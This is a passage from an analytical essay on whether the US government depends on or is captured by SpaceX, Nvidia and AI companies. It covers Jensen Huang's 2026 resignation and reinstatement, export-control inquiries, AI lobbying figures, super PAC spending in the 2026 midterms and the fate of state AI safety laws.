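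Trump didn't cancel the contracts either. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed them after the quarrel and concluded that they could not drop most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA depended on them. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the government has published no review. The report is plausible because the alternatives were weak. Boeing's rival to Dragon developed faults when it carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024, and it came back empty. The astronauts went home in a Dragon the next March.

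The government had prepared better in the case of military satellites. Two months before the quarrel, the Space Force had assigned 28 of 54 future launches to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin. SpaceX was the cheapest and most reliable, so the Space Force could have saved money by buying every launch from it. Buying from the other two was a way of paying for substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply a state could replace what a firm supplies. Neither competitor could have taken over SpaceX's launches immediately in 2025, so the government still could not have dropped SpaceX then, but it may be able to in the 2030s.

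Ukraine has had less choice. Its army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. Musk has said that in September of that year he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine could not compel him. The Pentagon later signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave an allied government some say over the terms. European satellite companies offered to help but had far fewer terminals and much less capacity.

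Trump threatened to punish Musk for criticising him, not to enforce the law, and a government should probably find it hard to cancel contracts over criticism. But the review still matters, because a state would normally use the same threat to discipline a contractor that broke the law. If officials could not drop SpaceX over a quarrel, they could not easily drop it over a safety violation.

In February 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop a case it had brought against SpaceX in 2023, in which it accused the company of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. Musk was then one of the president's closest advisers. The case would not have interrupted any launches, so his political influence explains the decision better than the government's dependence on SpaceX does.

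### Nvidia's influence before the crisis

Nvidia has more than 90 percent of the market for chips that run AI systems. Trump said in July 2025 that he had thought of breaking the company up to give it some competition, "before I learned the facts here". *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that his aides told him this would be much harder than he expected, because rivals would struggle to catch up soon with Nvidia's years of development. Deciding against a break-up because nobody could replace the firm is close to a definition of dependence. But Trump was telling a story at a conference, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the audience. He named no legal case that officials had dropped, and being large does not break American antitrust law.

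Huang had also persuaded the government to reverse an export ban. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep them from the Chinese army. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Huang travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. He argued that the ban would give a huge market to Chinese competitors. In July, within days of a meeting in the Oval Office, Nvidia announced that the sales could resume.

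This meets some of the standard for capture. Huang intended the change and worked for it, and the timing suggests that he helped cause it. But the government said the change was part of a wider trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and an honest official could accept Huang's argument. Whether the decision harmed the public depends on how much the chips helped China, which experts disagree about.

The government then gave itself a financial interest in the sales. It approved exports to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25 percent share, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That share would bring in $2.5 billion for every $10 billion of H200 sales in China. This is small in the federal budget, but when an agency refuses a licence, the government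 now gives up revenue.

### Eleven days without Huang

On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The relationship raises national security concerns because American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed chips to China. Nobody has proved either claim. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, and Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

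Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14 percent that morning but closed 4.3 percent lower, at $166.19, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*. The company's value then dropped from about $4.2 trillion on 11 November to $3.14 trillion on 20 November, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia лишилась триллиона долларов после ухода Хуанга*, which cites Business Insider. Nvidia also published its quarterly results in those days, and investors were selling technology shares in general, so Huang's absence caused an unknown part of the loss.

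Nvidia kept supplying chips throughout. The board appointed Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive, and the company said its operations, customer commitments and product plans would continue without interruption. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, told CBS News (*Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value*) that customers buy Nvidia's computing power, software and networking, and that these advantages wouldn't disappear with its chief executive. Trump at first proposed Tim Cook of Apple as successor.

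He soon changed his mind. The board had rejected Huang's offer to return and said it was not considering him. Over the weekend of 21 November, Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials lobbied the directors to take him back. Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the country needed Huang at Nvidia to ensure the prosperity of "not only the Company, but the American Economy". Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'* reports that Trump also told an interviewer Huang could take the next plane to China and get whatever he wanted there. Trump made Nvidia's argument for it, while UBS's executives had to hint at their own departure.

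On Monday 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that his return posed no risk to national security, Mollman reported in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The shares closed at $165.05, up more than 31 percent, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The rise added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value in a day but left the shares about 5 percent below their price before the resignation.

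On the day of the rise, investors also learned of legal assurances to Nvidia's board. Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he had assured the directors that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if they rehired Huang, according to Osmonbekov. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* gives a narrower account of the assurances. If Trump's version is right, part of the trillion-dollar gain may have been the value of an expected pardon rather than of Huang himself. In Rogelberg's (2026) *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security*, one corporate governance expert says that Huang's return became inevitable once the board knew that it was no longer legally vulnerable.

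The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had also discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. An official said the law could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would cut its profits. The Pentagon told Cook (2026) that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the officials named had proposed using the law (*Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

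Whatever happened at the Pentagon, the government put heavy pressure on a private company, which is the reverse of ordinary capture. Such pressure can also be a sign of dependence, because a state that relies on a firm may both interfere in how it is run and protect it from the law to keep it healthy. In this case the state seems to have worried less about the supply of chips than about the stock market. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang's return followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (2026) concluded that the episode showed how central the market is to Trump's decisions.

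There were also other motives. Trump calls Huang a close friend, and Trump's investment accounts bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia shares in September. Nvidia gave a reported $25 million towards the new White House ballroom, which Huang says the White House asked for. Someone close to the discussions offered a better reason, saying Trump thought working closely with Huang was the best way to protect national security and had seen no evidence that Huang had broken the law. More than one of these explanations could be true, and no public document shows which mattered most.

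### The export-control inquiries

The strongest evidence that a rule went unenforced is the case of Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments reported in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, did not bar Megaspeed from buying advanced technology without a licence until late November 2026, 17 months later, when Congress was already investigating.

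CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing* notes that critics blame the Commerce Department for not stopping Megaspeed's purchases in 2025, and Tangermann's (2026) *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* mentions a report that the department fought an investigation of the company. The New York Times reported that officials briefed Trump in 2025 on intelligence about Huang's relationship, and that he chose not to act. If these reports are accurate, the government had reasons to look into Megaspeed long before it acted. The reports do not explain the delay, and officials may have been protecting Nvidia, protecting a counter-intelligence operation, or waiting for evidence that would stand up in court.

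Congress began to question Huang after his return, and on 1 December he spent almost 12 hours with leaders of two House committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things he said he did not know or recall, including how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had checked the company and why it had stopped selling to it. The committee's Republican majority chose what to include, but Democrats who attended were just as dissatisfied.

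Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, and Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia had announced that week that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The officer will report to the board and to Huang, whose conduct is part of Congress's investigation.

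At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that one of the main questions was why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

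The Justice Department is still conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and the SEC is examining Nvidia. Trump's reported promise would mainly affect cases against Nvidia itself, since he controls the agencies that would bring them. He has told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance, so he has not declared the matter closed. Other parts of the state may not accept a president's decision that a firm is too important to punish. Congress can't bring cases itself, but it can force officials to explain a decision not to prosecute, and Democrats, who will control it from January, have promised more hearings.

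### Whether AI companies are too big to fail

If the government would go this far for a chief executive, it might also rescue an AI company that ran out of money. In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for loans for AI data centres. She soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised no federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major companies making AI models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

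Worries about the industry's finances grew over the next year. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) drew attention to AI companies' debt and to circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. In November Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote an op-ed about the rescue question.

Circular financing makes a company's health hard to judge. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit, but it has $3 billion less cash and now owns shares in the AI company. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

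Debt spreads the loss further. If a data-centre operator has borrowed $30 billion to buy chips, expecting to rent them to the same AI company, it cannot repay its lenders when the rent stops. The lenders seize the chips and sell them, which lowers the price of used chips and therefore the value of the collateral behind other data-centre loans. Real deals create similar financial links between AI companies and their suppliers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips.

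This is contagion, but slower than a bank run. Unlike bank depositors, an AI company's investors can't demand their money back at any time, and its lenders mostly have to wait until the date in the contract. A court could keep the company's models running during bankruptcy, as General Motors' factories kept working in 2009, if someone paid for the electricity and the computers. Customers who lost access to one model could switch to another, at some cost, as the Pentagon did.

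Nvidia's bad week in November 2026 was a small test of whether its trouble would spread to its competitors. On the day Huang resigned, shares in companies tied to Nvidia fell sharply. CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, lost 8.1 percent, and Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, lost 12 percent. Nebius, another cloud company, lost 18 percent, but it had also cut its revenue forecast that day. AMD and Broadcom, which sell competing chips, each gained more than 4 percent. Investors seem to have thought that Nvidia's trouble would help its competitors, whereas Wachovia's lenders and depositors had fled when Washington Mutual closed.

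The test is limited because Nvidia was still very profitable and nobody expected it to default soon. Even so, the cost of insuring its debt against default came close to a record, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. A company that depends on new borrowing every few months, as some data-centre operators do, could fail much faster than Nvidia. If insurance companies, pension funds and banks held enough of its debt, the losses could reach people who had never heard of the company.

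On this evidence, AI companies are not systemically important in the way large banks are, though the debt behind their data centres could become so. But governments can step in without a systemic crisis. Nvidia's shareholders lost about $1 trillion in November, and the White House spent a weekend working to reverse the loss even though no bank had failed and no customer had gone without chips. The state has also become a shareholder in many companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 49 government investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, including a 10 percent stake in Intel, a chipmaker that had fallen behind its competitors.

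If lenders think the White House will not let a large AI company fail, they will charge it lower interest rates, as they have with large banks, whatever officials say about bailouts. Sacks's promise of no bailout will hold only if the next president is willing to keep it when markets are falling.

### Which supplier could the government replace?

The three cases differ most in how quickly the government could have found another supplier.

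| Supplier | Possible replacements | What the government did | Did dependence stop it from enforcing a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (AI models) | OpenAI, Google and xAI, within months | Excluded it from Pentagon contracts | No |
| SpaceX (launches) | Two companies for some satellites, nobody soon for astronauts | Threatened to cancel contracts, then kept them | No known case |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | Several competitors, over years | Gave up the idea of a break-up, and by Trump's account promised not to punish the company | Possibly |

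The order fits the enforcement condition, since the government was harshest towards the supplier it could replace most easily. The size of the Pentagon's direct purchases alone does not explain the pattern, because it bought far less from Nvidia than from SpaceX, yet both were hard for the government to act against.

Trump's personal relationships fit the same order almost as well. He was hostile to Anthropic, which he accused of endangering American lives, and he considers Huang a friend. SpaceX helps separate the two explanations, because its contracts survived a review that took place while Trump and Musk were enemies. Dependence can evidently protect a firm whose owner is on bad terms with the president. Nvidia had both the government's dependence and Trump's friendship in its favor, so it is impossible to say which produced the promise.

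It is also too early to say that the promise harmed the public. Officials had not finished any case against Nvidia by early December 2026, and they may find that it did nothing illegal. If the investigations find violations and the agencies impose no penalty, that would be good evidence of dependence, friendship or both. The Commerce Department's 17-month delay in acting against Megaspeed is a clearer failure, but punishing Megaspeed would have done the United States almost no harm. Dependence could explain that delay only if officials feared that a case against Megaspeed would lead to Nvidia.

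Replacements for Nvidia may be getting easier to find. Nvidia's shares had fallen 15 percent in 2026 by the day Huang resigned, while an index of semiconductor companies had risen 47 percent, which suggests that investors expected its competitors to do well. The government could speed this up by buying some of its AI computing from other chipmakers, even at a higher price, as the Space Force does with launches.

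## AI companies' lobbying and election spending, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's chief executive could make his case to Trump in person. AI companies also use the more ordinary methods of hiring lobbyists and paying for election advertising, and American law makes them disclose much of what they spend on both. Money is therefore the easiest channel of capture to measure, though its effects are much harder to determine.

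### Lobbying

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, by PowerMap's count, and almost seven times as much in 2024. Anthropic's and Nvidia's lobbying spending also started low. All three still spend far less than Meta, which develops AI models but also lobbies on many other issues.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.75 million |
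| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $4.9 million | Between $3.4 million and $5.4 million |
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | About $19 million |

Most of the 2025 figures are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The last column is the sum of quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia's total is a range because its first-quarter spending is known only to have been below $2 million. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia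 set US lobbying spending records* reports that Nvidia first passed that level in the third quarter.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. That makes Nvidia harder to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total differs from the sum of the same three reports. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own figure normally already includes.

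Companies in many other industries now lobby on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2020. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' fees for AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. The count of 3,570 would include someone who raised AI once on behalf of a hospital, so it is a better measure of how widely the subject has spread than of the AI industry's strength.

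These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed export controls, AI legislation, a child-safety bill and the Pentagon's policies on supply-chain risk and acceptable use. Those Pentagon policies were the subject of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The form requires companies to disclose the subjects of their lobbying but not their positions. It also shows where lobbyists used to work, and all three new ones Anthropic named had worked in Congress or the White House. One was President Biden's liaison with the Senate until January 2025.

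Spending to lobby for a stricter law therefore looks the same as spending to lobby for a weaker one. Not all of the money in the 2026 elections opposed regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Two super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of such committees, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light federal regulation that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost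 in South Carolina*.

Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, started a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be used on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a donation that pays for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

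Both groups followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024, Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars opposing candidates who wanted strict rules for cryptocurrency and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Such spending can also influence politicians who are never attacked, because they see what happens to those who are.

Estimates of the two networks' spending differ because they cover different things:

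| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal election records |
| Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| NDTV Profit | Over $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future | The whole midterm campaign, with Public First's total supplied by the group itself |

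The amounts in the last row add up to at least $117 million, almost 50% more than the tracker's total. Some of the difference comes from races outside Congress, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. Public First's own total may also include costs that it does not have to report as spending on a particular candidate.

AI money was a small part of the campaign by either network's total. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

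### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts spending for him at $19 million because it counts all the super PACs that supported him for his views on AI safety. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, a little less than the sum of Stan's figures.

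The result is poor evidence that the attacks worked. Bores lost even though his side spent about twice as much, so neither side's money decided the race in any simple way. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued just before the vote that the attacks had gained him support. An activist quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He might have been just as close without the advertisements, but they plausibly helped him, because few voters would otherwise have heard of a state assemblyman's AI bill.

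Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies involved that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future failed if it hoped to replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent, but if it mainly wanted to frighten other legislators, it could still claim to have shown them that writing an AI law brings millions of dollars of attack advertising.

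The victory also lost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second planned donation of $25 million. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only Democrat Leading the Future had named among its funders, said he would not give again. An AI-run firm with hardly any employees would not have faced this restraint from its staff.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 says little

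Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85 percent) won in November, according to a count NDTV Profit made before two of the races had been called. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 of them (59 percent) won.

But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in seats their party was almost certain to win. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 38 of the 48 each had a 98 percent chance of winning and the other ten had an even chance. Without any outside help, about 37 of the 38 and five of the ten would win, so a group that spent one dollar on each candidate could expect about 42 wins.

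A spokesman for the super PAC Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money went to losing candidates. White calls Fairshake's approach a strategy of backing the winners, which rewards politicians for loyalty and makes the super PAC look powerful.

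Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending to support her at $4.8 million, from two linked super PACs, while NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million.

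A better test is whether the winners do what their backers want. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These are campaign statements, and votes on bills may differ. Spending in a safe seat can still get a group a sympathetic hearing, which may be enough if it mainly wants to stop bills.

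Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It chose more candidates with a record on AI, so its victories are a better guide to the next Congress, though they don't show that its money caused them. Public opinion had moved in its favour. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in which about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less inclined to back a candidate. Politicians read such polls, even though people are not always good at predicting what would change their vote.

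### What happened to the laws

The companies won their clearest victory before either super PAC existed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and won several, including the removal of a proposed state agency, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out large models instead of risky uses.

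A year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, endorsed the bill. Of all these laws, SB 53 comes closest to requiring what a leading company already did, but it gave the state its first enforceable rules for advanced models.

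The AI industry lost the vote on the RAISE Act in New York's legislature but got much of what it wanted from the governor, Kathy Hochul. She signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days.

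The main fight in Washington was over preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, claims that OpenAI and most of those companies want preemption. Anthropic opposed the ban and supported state safety laws, according to Legis1.

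In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The companies' allies had won the president's support but had not secured the legislation they wanted. Officials also pressured individual legislators. The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop a bill requiring AI companies to be more open. He refused, and won his race for the state Senate in 2026.

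By the 2026 election Congress had passed neither preemption nor a general AI safety law, although members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI promised the White House that they would adopt internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, but the agreement was voluntary and carried no legal penalty.

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, describes two other cases from 2026. It claims that the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety, and that Meta tried to add immunity from child-safety lawsuits to a bill meant to protect children online. If the account is right, the first case is more about access to the president than spending on lobbyists, and the second would be an attempt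 at capture.

Federal lobbying totals omit much of this history. The companies obtained their most concrete concessions from the governors of California and New York, and federal reports mostly exclude spending on lobbying state officials.

### Researchers who looked for capture

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for 40 to 60 minutes each about how AI companies try to influence policy. Most of the experts were in universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and two worked or had worked in Congress. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry might influence officials and asked which mattered most.

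Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence through academic research and nine mentioned control of information. Only four considered donations and gifts important, but the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future started. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none.

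The sample is small, and the interviews record only what experts believed companies did. The table may also have prompted answers the experts would not otherwise have given. But companies keep most such influence private, and Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen some of it. One former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details because they would always know more about them than officials did.

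In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and press reports, then looked for examples in 100 news articles. The articles covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 examples. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, most often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. They conclude that governments should treat capture as an emergency.

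Their count shows that the press often reports this behaviour and which arguments companies and governments use most, but not how often the behaviour changed a rule. A company that says regulation slows innovation is making an argument that may be correct, and a company that breaks copyright law does not necessarily influence any official. Few of the 249 examples would pass Carpenter and Moss's three-part test on the evidence of a news article alone.

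### The charge that safety rules are capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said hurt start-ups. His accusation applies Stigler's theory to AI, with an established company seeking rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

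*Law Proofing the Future* makes a similar argument without accusing any one company. It argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour the large companies that help shape them, and that courts can deal with most harms from AI under general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested one way such laws might favour a large company, which may want its existing practices made compulsory so that only its competitors face new costs.

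SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, as Amodei pointed out when he answered Sacks. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of it, and one with $600 million would spend 0.8 percent. The second company would be at a real disadvantage, but it is far larger than most start-ups, and a company with revenue of $20 million would pay nothing.

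The other companies' positions also count against Sacks's accusation. If strict rules protected large AI developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have supported SB 1047, but they opposed it. Only three of the 17 experts in 2024 mentioned companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues note that companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, have accused others of seeking capture when it suited them.

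Anthropic still has an interest in the outcome. Safety rules help a company that markets itself as careful, and export controls hurt its Chinese competitors. As Peltzman pointed out about large banks, a company can gain from a rule without having distorted it. Sacks's charge would be stronger if Anthropic had asked for duties that served no safety purpose or had opposed the exemption for smaller developers, but it seems to have done neither.

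In autumn 2026, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, opposed Amodei's call for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies agree to slow down together. She said his plan amounted to letting them police themselves. She agrees with *Law Proofing the Future* that existing laws already apply to AI, but she also wants compulsory testing and the break-up of the largest companies. An exemption deserves particular suspicion because an agreement to slow down for safety could also protect its members from competition, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose it served.

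### Whether money buys policy

Decades of political science research have found that campaign donations affect policy less than most people expect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) asked why companies spent so little if policy was for sale, given that the government spends trillions. The paper reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations changed how members of Congress voted, and roughly three-quarters found no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Much of the apparent influence disappears once researchers account for a legislator's party and views, since donors tend to support people who already agree with them. The paper concluded that most donations are more like other forms of political participation than like investments.

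Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in the year that Trump relaxed the ban on selling its most advanced chips to China. The ban cost the company an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, about ten thousand times what it spent on lobbying. If so little money could buy such a decision, every company with a comparable problem would spend far more. The personal access that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has to Trump is a likelier explanation for the decision.

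In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for about four years and interviewed lobbyists on every side. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues, and the side with more money did not reliably win. Wealthy groups often had poorer allies and faced other wealthy groups. Defenders of existing policy had the strongest advantage, because they could stop a bill by blocking it at any one stage.

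AI policy mostly fits that pattern. The companies disagree with one another, and both camps have rich backers. Inertia in Congress has blocked a national safety law, which suits Leading the Future, but it has also blocked the preemption that the group was founded to win. In California, the opponents of SB 1047 needed to persuade only the governor.

The older findings may not settle the matter, because both works rely on evidence from before 2010, when court decisions made super PACs possible. A threat to spend millions against one legislator may work differently from a donation of a few thousand dollars. Studies of votes also miss influence on details such as the size of a fine, and New York cut its fines in private negotiations after the vote. The bank studies found the clearest signs of influence in enforcement, which attracts less attention than legislation. Officials have hardly begun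 to enforce AI laws, so nobody can yet say whether they will treat companies that lobby more gently.

Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that they studied only issues that had already reached lobbyists and officials, so they could not measure influence over which issues get that far. Most of the experts in Wei's study thought AI companies were most influential at this earlier stage.

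## AI-written comments and AI persuasion aimed at agencies

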